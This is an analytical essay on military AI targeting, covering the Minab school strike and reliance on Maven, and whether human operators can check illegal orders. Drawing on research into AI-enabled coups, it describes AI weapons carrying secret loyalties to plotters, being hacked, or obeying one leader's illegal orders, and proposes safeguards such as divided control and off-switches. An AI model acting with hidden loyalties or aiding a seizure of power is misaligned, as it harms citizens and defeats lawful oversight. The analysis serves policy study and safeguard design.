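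In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without telling the public. The Straits Times' *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*, another Bloomberg report, describes a planned move from systems in which a human initiates each action to what the new chapter on the future of targeting calls "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Patriot crews already did this kind of monitoring in automatic mode, and Hawley thought people were very poor at it.

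The doctrine also contains a warning against over-reliance on AI without human oversight. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not provide them.

President Donald Trump then ordered a new version of Directive 3000.09. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to issue it and 120 days to develop a curriculum on the capabilities and limitations of AI. Mondaq dates the memorandum to 5 June, so the new directive was due on 3 September. It appears that no update had been made public by early December. The Pentagon may have an unpublished one, since about two months passed before Bloomberg revealed the targeting doctrine.

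The Pentagon is expanding its use of autonomous weapons. Work on a new Autonomous Warfare Command was under way two months after the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, proposed it, according to Vincent (2026), *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

### The school at Minab

The school stood on land that had belonged to a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the most powerful of Iran's armed forces. By 2017, walls separated it from the base and it had its own entrances. The school operated openly, and a satellite picture from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings.

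The American targeting database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An intelligence analyst noticed changes there as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to that database. In 2026, staff entered the old classification into Maven with other possible targets, and the site became a recommended target for the first day. Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and its grounds.

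Published death tolls differ. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) gives the United Nations' figure. Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman, gave the most detailed breakdown. Mehr News, an Iranian agency with an obvious interest in the case, reported it.

| Origin of the figure | All deaths | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg, September 2026 | More than 150 | At least 123 |
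| Bloomberg, June 2026 | Not given | About 120 |
| UN fact-finding mission | 157 | Not given |
| Thomas Massie | At least 156 | At least 120 pupils |
| Iranian state media, quoted by CNN | Not given | At least 168 |

Massie's total includes 26 teachers, seven parents trying to get their children out, and a teacher's unborn child. Iranian state media's figure for children is higher than the other sources' totals for everyone, so it may be a count of all the dead. Massie mentioned that some reports put the total at 170.

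By early March, a preliminary American review had found that the United States was probably responsible for the school strike. A full investigation began that month, and lawmakers demanded its findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report of a further delay. Officials told Bloomberg in September that the investigation had been nearly complete for several months. The Pentagon had still not published it in late October.

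The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. It said the American failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility.

### What AI contributed to the mistake

The officials involved in the inquiry said some Centcom staff relied too heavily on Maven. These staff expected the software to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, and the officials did not know why. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

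Both accounts could be true. The record was wrong before it entered Maven, so the software could have read it correctly. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026) notes that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school. The reporting also does not establish that staff working without AI would have caught the error, since they would have started from the same record.

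If the officials are right, though, some of the staff wrongly believed that their main tool checked whether records were out of date, which gave them a reason not to check this themselves. This differs slightly from the failing in the aircraft experiment, where people accepted a wrong answer, and it should be easier to correct. An instructor could explain in a few minutes that the tool does not make this check, then give trainees some files with old records to see who asks whether they are current.

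### Whether a more careful person would have stopped the strike

Even if everyone who handled the file had had an unusually strong aversion to killing children, that aversion would have given a targeting officer in 2026 no reason to stop. She would have read that the site was a Revolutionary Guard facility, and nothing in the classification suggested children. The analyst in 2019 did what someone with that aversion should do, but the warning had no effect. No one was given a plainly unlawful order to refuse, as a soldier might be if told to attack peaceful protesters at home.

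Asking how old the pictures were would have been a more useful habit, but it is unclear whether the answer would have been enough. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a New York Times finding that targeting officials used satellite imagery about seven years old, which did not show the school. But commercial pictures already showed the walls and the playground by early 2019, seven years before the strike. Either the military's imagery was older than reported, or it showed signs of a school that nobody recognised.

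This difference matters for training because a careful look could have saved the school only if the signs were there. Otherwise, the officer would have needed a newer picture and the time to request it. The West Point cadets who resisted wrong advice about aircraft had a guide in front of them to check it against, and Centcom's staff may have had nothing as good.

Time was short because the Trump administration had demanded an overwhelming air assault, which compressed the period for finalising targets. Suppose it takes ten minutes to compare a target with a recent picture. For 1,000 targets, this makes about 167 hours of work, or a little over eight hours each for 20 people:

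1,000 × 10 minutes ÷ 60 ÷ 20 ≈ 8.3 hours

On these invented figures, Centcom could have done the check in one long shift, but only someone with authority over the schedule could have set that shift aside. A targeting officer who spent ten minutes on every file when her colleagues spent two would have fallen behind, and her commander could have given her files to someone faster.

Her caution might still have helped if she had known where to apply it. She could have skipped the missile launchers in open desert and spent her spare minutes on buildings in towns. To do that, she would have needed some knowledge of where civilians were likely to be, which a separate group of specialists used to provide.

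### The specialists who were missing

After an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon built up teams to reduce civilian harm. The teams mapped where civilians lived and worked, estimated how many would be present, and suggested less dangerous ways to strike. Hegseth dismantled most of them. Headcount across several teams fell by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people, and Centcom's team shrank from ten to one. The Pentagon's inspector general reported in May 2026 that this work had lost staff and funding.

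No one from these teams reviewed the Minab site. Officials blamed both the cuts and a decision to leave the teams out of planning. Such reviews had become routine, though they were not required. A review might not have caught the mistake, since the specialists could have started with the same record and the same old images. But mapping the surroundings would at least have made someone look for schools.

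These cuts reduced restraint in the targeting process, even if the remaining staff cared about civilians as much as before. Leaders had removed the people whose only job was to protect civilians, and who therefore did not have to weigh that against clearing the queue.

Massie, who blames Defence Secretary Hegseth for the cuts, also accused him in articles of impeachment of systematically destroying the rules of engagement meant to limit civilian deaths. Massie is a political opponent, and the limits on expected civilian deaths for the Iran campaign are not public. Those limits are unlikely to explain Minab, because planners who believed that the building was military presumably expected few civilian deaths or none. Such limits matter more where staff know that families are present, as the Israeli officers often did.

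### The reply that humans decide and the law applies

Hegseth told a Senate committee in spring 2026, "We follow the law and humans make decisions." CBS News reported that he would not directly answer whether that would always be the case. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands Centcom, said AI helped his staff process information while people kept the final authority over what to hit and when. Retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision at Minab.

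The reply is probably right about authority. No published evidence contradicts it, and the law of armed conflict holds commanders responsible for limiting civilian casualties as far as feasible, whatever technology they use. They cannot avoid an inquiry by blaming a program. Gary Corn, a former military lawyer, told CNN that investigators would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI output.

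The military also has good reasons to want speed. General Michael Kurilla, who led Centcom before Cooper, said the command had built a system to attack more than 1,000 targets every 24 hours. Destroying an enemy's missiles on the first day prevents him from firing them later. American officers also expect their opponents to adopt the same technology.

But the reply does not address the main worry about Minab, that the person who decided may have known very little. Nadibaidze defines human agency as requiring understanding, time and the power to affect the result. An officer who approves a list of sites, wrongly believing that software has checked the age of every record, has only the power to affect the result. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

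Legal review has a similar weakness, because a lawyer can only judge the facts in the file. Even when the facts are correct, a lawful strike may be unwise or cruel. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, explains that under British targeting doctrine a legal adviser considers whether forces could lawfully strike a target, and a policy adviser considers whether they should. Summers has political consequences in mind, such as losing an ally's support. But the policy discussion is also a natural place to object on moral grounds, and it has no fixed rule that a program could apply in seconds.

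Summers thinks Western armies cannot select targets at machine speed and keep their present form of oversight. He wants governments to agree now on which judgments humans must make, and to use AI to improve oversight as well as to find targets. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that software could compare each proposed target with public maps and send any conflict to a person. At Minab, such a check might have protected more children than a compassionate officer working from an old photograph.

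An American officer in Morocco told CBS News that he would never be comfortable delegating "the decision that I hold as an officer" to AI. General Dagvin Anderson, who leads American forces in Africa, called the idea of AI taking over lethal responsibilities "ghoulish", but he also thought it would be foolish not to adopt the technology. Their remarks suggest that a professional norm of personal responsibility has survived the arrival of Maven, though it is less clear what that norm requires of an officer who has three minutes to decide.

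### The people who build and connect the systems

The analyst's 2019 warning failed because it was stored in a system that did not feed the targeting database. Perhaps nobody decided to keep the two apart, but the people who planned and paid for connections between such systems had more influence over what Centcom's staff could know than the staff did. Engineers might never ask what happens to a warning after someone types it in unless they regard civilian harm as part of their own job rather than the lawyers'.

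After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the underlying intelligence for anything that should rule a target out. An unnamed person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions have already caught some anomalies. If that is right, software can apply a norm of restraint to every file, including those that a tired operator would have approved without scrutiny. It also means that neither Palantir nor the government had treated this check as essential before the strike. Palantir considered data quality the government's responsibility, while some government staff thought the software handled it.

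Some developers have a military outlook. Several former senior military officials work for Palantir, some of them inside Centcom's headquarters in Florida, where they keep the software running. They may understand an operator's needs better than a programmer who has never served, but they are less likely to bring the outsider's view that Janowitz hoped technicians would supply.

Anthropic tried to bring in norms from outside by insisting that the military not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which its chief executive considered too unreliable. Hegseth called him an "ideological lunatic", and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, though its forces went on using Claude. The company's limits would not have prevented the strike on the school, since by all accounts a person approved it.

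Trump's memorandum reduces the scope for such limits. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable or restrict an AI system on which American forces depend, and must generally end contracts with firms that repeatedly act against the policy. Huntington would probably have approved, because an elected government should decide how its army fights, not an unelected software firm. But a company with a sound objection has less power to make the government listen.

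That leaves more of the supervision to the Pentagon. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four of the ten officials told the GAO that their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after its release. The sample is small and some projects were at an early stage, so the figures may not hold for the other projects. Officials said they needed more access to people who understood the principles. The office that helps teach the principles had permission to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three posts by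 February 2026.

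## The proposal that human operators serve as a check on illegal orders

The most ambitious reason for wanting operators to keep civilian norms is that they might refuse a plainly illegal order, such as to fire on peaceful protesters or to surround a parliament so that a president who has lost an election can stay in office. A ruler who wanted this used to need soldiers to do it, and soldiers sometimes refused. As machines take over more of the soldiers' work, the people who still run the machines or approve what they do may be the last who can refuse. Centcom's staff received no plainly illegal order before the Minab strike.

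### How automation could remove the power to refuse

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, point out that even dictators depend on other people. A ruler needs soldiers to use force and officials to carry out policy, and any of them can refuse, resign or tell a journalist. But developers could build AI systems that obey a single person, and once such systems can do everything a soldier does, a ruler no longer has to persuade anyone.

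In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an episode of the AI risk podcast AXRP, Davidson said that American military personnel strongly oppose breaking the law and expect their comrades to oppose it too, so a president would get little help from them in a coup. But he thought it might be completely legal, under current law, to program military robots to follow the president's instructions.

Military robots could obey illegal orders even if nobody was planning a coup when the army bought them. In one scenario that Davidson and colleagues describe, a country fears war with a rival and rushes to replace soldiers with machines. The developers train the machines to follow both the law and the head of state but do not settle which comes first, so the machines obey some illegal orders.

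The argument concerns AI far more capable than any that existed when the three researchers published it in April 2025. People still operate most military systems, and the researchers note that developers design today's military AI to follow instructions and leave human operators responsible for staying within the law. Operators are therefore already the check on illegal orders, at least formally.

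Soldiers have provided more restraint in some countries than in others. Coups have been rare in mature democracies. Davidson and colleagues cite figures showing more than 200 successful coups elsewhere between 1950 and 2010, and human soldiers took part in them. The protection that automation would remove is therefore stronger in some countries than in others.

The researchers describe four ways to stage a coup with military AI. The last column of the table extends their account to operators.

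| Route | What happens | What an operator could do |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed chain of command | The systems obey one leader even when his orders are illegal | Refuse, if the order has to pass through her |
| Secret loyalty | Someone has trained the systems to serve him while they appear to serve the army | Switch them off, if she notices and has a switch |
| Hacking | An attacker takes over some systems and disables others | The same, if the switch still works |
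| Secret build-up | A leader or a company makes new weapons in automated factories | Nothing, because the weapons never reach her unit |

Even an ideal operator could therefore refuse only on the first route. An army that relies on her there has to assume that she will recognise the order as illegal and be willing to refuse it, that her refusal will stop the system, and that her commander cannot give the job to someone else. Davidson and colleagues do not make these assumptions, but there is some historical evidence on each.

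### What Hugh Thompson could see at My Lai

On 16 March 1968, American soldiers killed several hundred unarmed villagers at My Lai in South Vietnam. The US Army later counted 347 dead, and the Vietnamese memorial lists 504. Warrant Officer Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, was scouting overhead. He marked wounded civilians with smoke so that troops on the ground would help them, but then found that soldiers had shot them.

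After seeing a ditch full of bodies, Thompson landed between a group of American soldiers and some villagers hiding from them. He told his two crewmen to fire on the soldiers if the soldiers fired on the villagers. He then persuaded other helicopter pilots to fly about ten people to safety, and his angry report to his superiors helped end the killing.

It took little knowledge of law for Thompson to recognise a crime, because he could see that the dead were old people, women and children, and that nobody was shooting back. The soldiers on the ground could see this too, although their officers had told them that the civilians would have left for market. A few refused to shoot, but many did not. Seeing the victims clearly was evidently not enough to make a soldier refuse, but Thompson could hardly have acted without seeing them.

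An operator may see no sign that an order is illegal. Suppose a president orders a strike on a building where he says terrorists are holding hostages, but the opposition's leaders are actually meeting there. The operator's screen shows a building, a label and a high score. At Minab, a false label got into the system by accident, but a leader planning a coup could put one there on purpose.

Software could also mislead an operator about whether an order is legal. Davidson and colleagues expect coup leaders to offer legal and moral justifications, as past coup leaders have, and to have AI that can search for loopholes. In another of their scenarios, most officers use the same AI adviser, and plotters hack it and use it to tell all of those officers at once that the coup already has the army's support.

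Contact with civilians might help an operator here mainly by giving her information that the software did not show her, rather than by influencing her values. For example, her brother might phone from the crowd to say that nobody is armed. She also knows her own capital better than a town in Iran. But a commander who expects trouble can confine his operators to base and take away their phones.

### Whether conscripts refuse to shoot

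Protesters often believe that conscripts will not fire on them. Cebul and Grewal (2022), in *Military Conscription and Nonviolent Resistance*, quote Yassine Ayari, a Tunisian activist who was sure in 2011 that the army would not intervene. "The soldiers are ordinary citizens coming from working-class districts, whom the raffle chose," he said. He added that they served for only a year and had no training in repression.

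Cebul and Grewal tested this belief with an online survey during Algeria's mass protests of 2019. They reminded some respondents that the Algerian army consists largely of conscripts, and those respondents expected less repression and said they were more willing to protest. These respondents still thought officers might want to defend the regime, but expected ordinary soldiers to identify with the protesters and resist orders to attack them.

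The same article compares countries between 1945 and 2013. Conscription roughly doubled the likelihood that a nonviolent campaign would begin in a given year, after allowing for other influences. Campaigns against conscript armies also tended to be larger and to succeed more often, and more soldiers tended to change sides during them.

These results fit Janowitz's hope that citizen-soldiers keep their ties to society, but the Algerian experiment measured what protesters expect rather than what soldiers do. *Divided loyalty* (Margulies and Johnson, 2025) records whether soldiers appeared, and whether they used violence, on more than 36,000 days of protest in 168 countries between 1997 and 2015.

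The researchers found no evidence that conscript armies were less likely to use violence against protesters. Governments with conscription were also more likely to send soldiers against a protest, the opposite of what one would expect if rulers doubted their conscripts' loyalty. There was weak evidence that violence was slightly less likely where the military participation rate, roughly the share of the population that serves, was higher.

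Both studies could be right. Soldiers may change sides only near the end of a long campaign, after weeks of obeying orders, and those weeks would make up most of a count of protest days. Protesters who expect conscripts to be gentle may also take greater risks, which could lead to more clashes. Governments also choose which soldiers to send. One that doubts its conscripts can keep them in barracks and send a guard unit it trusts, and the country would still count as having conscription.

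For an army deciding who should operate its AI, the study of conduct matters more. It gives little reason to expect that using conscripts as operators would be enough to make them refuse illegal orders. My Lai also suggests this, since the company that did the killing included draftees, while Thompson was a volunteer who had served before.

### Obedience under supervision

Albrecht and Ohl (2016), in *Exit, Resistance, Loyalty*, explain soldiers' behaviour by their place in the hierarchy. When a ruler orders soldiers to suppress an uprising, they can use force as told, join the other side, or withdraw by staying in barracks, going into exile or holding their fire when deployed. The researchers interviewed more than 100 soldiers and witnesses from Bahrain, Yemen and Syria, all of which had uprisings in 2011.

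Albrecht summarised the findings in *Why some (but not all) Middle East militaries stand by their leaders*, published in The Washington Post. Top commanders usually obey at first because they prefer the rewards they already have to a gamble. Their subordinates have less to lose if the regime falls, and are the ones who shoot and get shot at, but they obey if their commanders can watch and punish them.

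In Bahrain, a small country where commanders could do both, almost all soldiers obeyed their orders. In Syria, the security services at first kept desertion low in the same way. As the war went on, the generals lost much of this control, and many conscripts and junior officers left or joined the rebels. Presumably many of these deserters had disliked their orders from the beginning and left once it became easier to get away, so their values need not have changed.

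Monitoring is a serious problem for the proposal that operators serve as a check on illegal orders, because few soldiers are as easy to watch as someone at a computer. An infantryman who does not want to hurt anyone can aim high and say that he missed. But a targeting program can record how long an operator looked at each file, what she rejected and how her colleagues handled similar cases. A commander could tell from this record which operators are reluctant to obey.

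Belgian cadets in the brain-scanner experiment refused harmful orders slightly less often than civilians did, although the experimenter had told them they could refuse. An operator in a real coup would have no such permission, and could expect prison for refusing if the coup succeeded.

### When doing nothing helps the plotters

Thompson had a helicopter, two armed crewmen and somewhere to land, so he could physically intervene. An operator can usually do less. She can withhold approval if the system waits for it. If the system fires on its own unless someone stops it, as Patriot did in automatic mode, she has to stop it in time and may not know that she needs to.

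When a ruler sends an army against protesters, soldiers can help the protesters by staying in their barracks, where they will not shoot anyone. *Staying Quartered* (Pion-Berlin, Esparza and Grisham, 2014), a study of military disobedience during civilian uprisings, takes its title from this kind of refusal. It is relatively easy for a soldier because he does not have to fight his comrades.

The same inaction can help a coup succeed. In the AXRP interview, Davidson explained why by drawing on *Seizing Power*, a book by the political scientist Naunihal Singh. Soldiers rarely want to fight one another, so most try to end up on the winning side. The plotters therefore seize a radio station and a few important buildings and announce that they have already won. If nobody contradicts them, people start to believe it. Davidson thought it would be enough for 10 per cent of an army's AI systems to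 be secretly loyal to the plotters, provided the other 90 per cent did nothing.

Coups have needed strikingly few soldiers. Davidson and colleagues cite the overthrow of presidents by 150 soldiers in Gabon and by 60 in Dahomey, now Benin, and a 1981 coup in Ghana that only ten soldiers carried out. In an army of 100,000, even if 99.9 per cent would refuse to take part in a coup, 100 people would still be willing:

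100,000 × 0.001 = 100

That is more than the plotters needed in Dahomey or Ghana. To protect a government from such a group, the other operators would have to warn people, defend buildings or switch off the weapons before they knew who was winning. Declining to take part would not be enough. Military training can help them intervene, since soldiers learn to act together under pressure. A gentle civilian who only wants no part in violence might stand aside, as the plotters need her to.

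### The general who refused in Beijing

Major General Xu Qinxian refused to enforce martial law in Beijing in 1989, when students and other citizens had filled Tiananmen Square. On 18 May, senior officers passed him an order from the Central Military Commission, which commands China's forces, to send his 38th Group Army into the capital, according to the indictment in Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order*.

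General Xu Qinxian refused to lead armed troops against the Tiananmen Square protests. A six-hour film of his secret trial appeared online in November 2025. Human Rights in China's *Trial Transcript of General Xu Qinxian* (2025) shows that he pointed out in the footage that the students were mixed in with the general public. The New York Times' *The Secret Trial of the General Who Refused to Attack Tiananmen Square* reports that he described his refusal as a matter of both conscience and professional judgment. He expected armed troops to cause chaos and bloodshed, and said that a commander who carried out martial law badly would become "a sinner in history".

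Neither Huntington's nor Janowitz's theory fits Xu's reasons neatly. He came from a family of small traders, but by 1989 he was a career officer in his fifties who commanded one of the army's most prestigious formations and had no civilian job to go back to. His professional judgment was that soldiers were unsuited to the task, but acting on it meant disobeying the authority that Huntington says a professional should serve.

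He lost his command and spent five years in prison for refusing, and his refusal did not save the protesters. Other officers took over the 38th Group Army, which was among the units that shot their way into the city on the night of 3 June. Soldiers killed hundreds of unarmed people, or thousands by some estimates.

The leadership also brought in units from other military regions. When the first convoys approached in May, crowds surrounded them and argued with the soldiers, and the convoys pulled back. Many of the troops who attacked in June had no ties to Beijing, and their officers had reportedly kept them away from newspapers and television.

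The 38th also fired, even though it was based only about 150 kilometres from Beijing, so the case does not show that outsiders will shoot where local soldiers will not. Obedient new commanders and isolation from the news may have mattered as much as where the soldiers came from. Too many things changed at once to separate these causes using this case alone.

Automation makes it easier to replace an operator who refuses. More than two weeks passed between Xu's refusal and the attack, and in that time other people could also have refused, or the government could have changed its mind. A program could send a rejected target to another operator in seconds.

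Automation also reduces the number of willing people a leader has to find. With Maven, about 20 people could do targeting work that once took more than 2,000. Suppose that one soldier in 20 would carry out an illegal order. To fill 2,000 posts with such people, a leader would have to search through 40,000 soldiers, and someone would surely notice. To fill 20 posts, he would have to search through 400:

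2,000 ÷ 0.05 = 40,000

20 ÷ 0.05 = 400

The one in 20 is invented, but the hundredfold difference depends only on the number of posts.

### Rotation that keeps ties and rotation that cuts them

Rotation between civilian life and service helps soldiers keep their ties to the public, but moving units between regions weakens local ties. Soldiers who have just arrived from 1,000 kilometres away are unlikely to have relatives in a crowd they are ordered to suppress, and may not share its dialect. A ruler who fears his people therefore has reason to move troops between regions.

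An elected government that fears its generals also has a reason to rotate them. A commander who stays in one region for ten years can hand out promotions, make friends with local businessmen and politicians, and gather soldiers who depend on him. Ali Mohsen was such a commander in Yemen. When he turned against President Ali Abdullah Saleh in 2011, his division followed him, and Albrecht attributes this to his leverage over his men, whose salaries he supplied directly.

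If Yemen had moved its generals every two years and paid soldiers from a central office, Mohsen's men would have had less reason to follow him. The president would have kept an army able to defend him. Yemen would also have been less likely to lose whole units at once; according to Albrecht, such losses hastened the state's collapse. A personal following helps a general mutiny against either a dictator or an elected government.

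An army could try to avoid the conflict by moving senior officers often, so that they find it hard to build a following, and leaving soldiers close to home, so that they keep their ties to their neighbours. This would not suit every country, since soldiers who live in a divided town may belong to one of the sides.

Remote control weakens both kinds of protection. Crews in Nevada have flown drones over Afghanistan, and a crew in a distant province could just as easily fly them over its own capital. A ruler would not have to send outsiders through crowds that might persuade them to disobey. Remote control also makes a local following less useful to a general, because headquarters could hand his drones to another crew unless he controls the communications link himself.

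No army seems to have studied how rotation affects its operators' readiness to refuse illegal orders. An army would also have to weigh any benefit of rotation against the loss of skill that Hawley saw in Patriot crews.

### Lawful machines and divided control

Davidson and colleagues recommend safeguards that depend less on the operator's character. Developers should train military AI to obey the law and refuse to take part in a coup, and many independent teams should test it on unusual cases before an army uses it. Several suppliers should provide the systems, so that one disloyal firm could not control them all. Using several suppliers only works if they do not all use the same company's AI to design their weapons.

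They also want to prevent any one person from directing enough force for a coup, and give two ways to do it. An army could keep its normal hierarchy and put each small group of machines under a different junior officer, so that a general could command a large force only through many subordinates. Or it could let the machines act as one large force but require several people to approve their orders, perhaps with a court that can veto them.

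Both designs still depend on people who will refuse, so they run into some of the same problems as relying on operators. Their advantage is that a plotter would have to win over more people. How much this helps depends on who chooses those people. Suppose again that one officer in 20 would approve an illegal order. If the plotter picks three approvers himself, he picks three of those. If an independent office draws them by lot, the chance that all three would approve is about one in 8,000:

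0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125

This assumes that each officer decides alone. If the officers can see one another's answers, one who thinks the coup has already won may approve because the other two did.

The researchers tentatively suggest a firm rule that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on their own country's citizens. Only human soldiers would deal with a domestic insurrection. This would preserve soldiers' power to refuse orders when it matters most, but the country would need to keep enough soldiers to make the rule practical. The researchers also propose a remote off-switch that is under human control and does not depend on the AI's judgment. Operators who held these switches would have a little of the power that Thompson had. But plotters would also want the switches, to disable the forces defending the government.

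A machine that strictly follows the law is not always a good substitute for a person with a conscience. The order to Xu came from the body entitled to command him, and a military court punished him for disobeying it. A law-abiding machine in his place might well have led the way into Beijing. Davidson and colleagues warn that in democracies, plotters may find a loophole that human soldiers would not take seriously. If developers instead train AI to defer to a committee that interprets the law, the committee could use the AI to seize power.

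Leaders could also remove the safeguards. The researchers answer that some safeguards, such as the terms of a contract between an AI company and a government, are hard for one side to remove alone. Those terms look less secure since President Trump's memorandum of June 2026 limited companies' power to restrict military AI.

Davidson and his co-authors do not propose training or rotating AI operators so that they will refuse illegal orders. They do want AI companies to protect whistleblowers and to let human employees keep some influence over AI development after machines could replace them, but these measures concern the firms. The studies of protest and mutiny are about soldiers in general. No one seems to have published a detailed version of the idea, so its supporters would have to work out what the training should contain. A natural exercise would be to give operators a simulated order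 against civilians in their own country, with a plausible legal excuse and a false label, and see who asks for evidence. The results would have to be kept from commanders, who could otherwise use them to avoid the operators most likely to question an order.

### Loyal operators and disobedient ones

The strongest objection to relying on operators is probably that leaders can choose them. Rulers have long put people they trust in charge of the forces that matter most. Members of Bahrain's ruling family held senior positions in its army, and in Yemen the president's son commanded the main troops that stayed loyal. A leader who prepares a coup over several years could fill targeting cells the same way, through ordinary-looking promotions and transfers. Rotation would give him an excuse to move operators who might refuse illegal orders.

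Independent control over appointments would make it harder for a leader to fill operator posts with loyalists. So would drawing operators from a broad draft and assigning them by lot, although armies like to choose technical staff for their ability, as Unit 8200 does. Even then, a leader could wait until a loyal crew was on duty, because he needs one only on the day of the coup.

The opposite danger is that operators will refuse orders they ought to obey. *Slow Rolls, Shoulder-Taps, and Coups* (Brooks and Pion-Berlin, 2022) describes the tactics soldiers use to influence political leaders' decisions, from bureaucratic and political methods to coercion. To "slow roll" an order is to deliberately delay carrying it out without openly refusing. An officer can do this to stop a massacre, but also to stop an elected government from ending a war or cutting his budget. The Unit 8200 reservists who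 refused in 2014 believed they were following their consciences, but other reservists condemned them for breaching their duty.

In 2011, Egypt's soldiers did not save President Hosni Mubarak from a popular uprising. The army's leaders then put themselves in charge of the transition and took over the power to make laws (Neu 2018). In July 2013, they seized power from Mohamed Morsi, the elected president. The army's refusal to save Mubarak was therefore not evidence that it generally respected the public's choices.

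An army can reduce the risk by teaching operators to refuse only clearly criminal orders, which is roughly what German law requires. An order to fire on unarmed demonstrators would be clearly criminal. But an order to guard a polling station might be innocent or the start of a coup, and the people giving it could describe it either way. If there is time, an operator could refer a doubtful order to a court or to someone outside her chain of command.

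An operator's political views are likely to influence which orders she finds doubtful. About a quarter of the West Point cadets in the 2019–20 survey supported the rules on staying out of politics only when the rules suited their party. An operator with that attitude might refuse an illegal order from a president she voted against but carry out the same order from one she supports.
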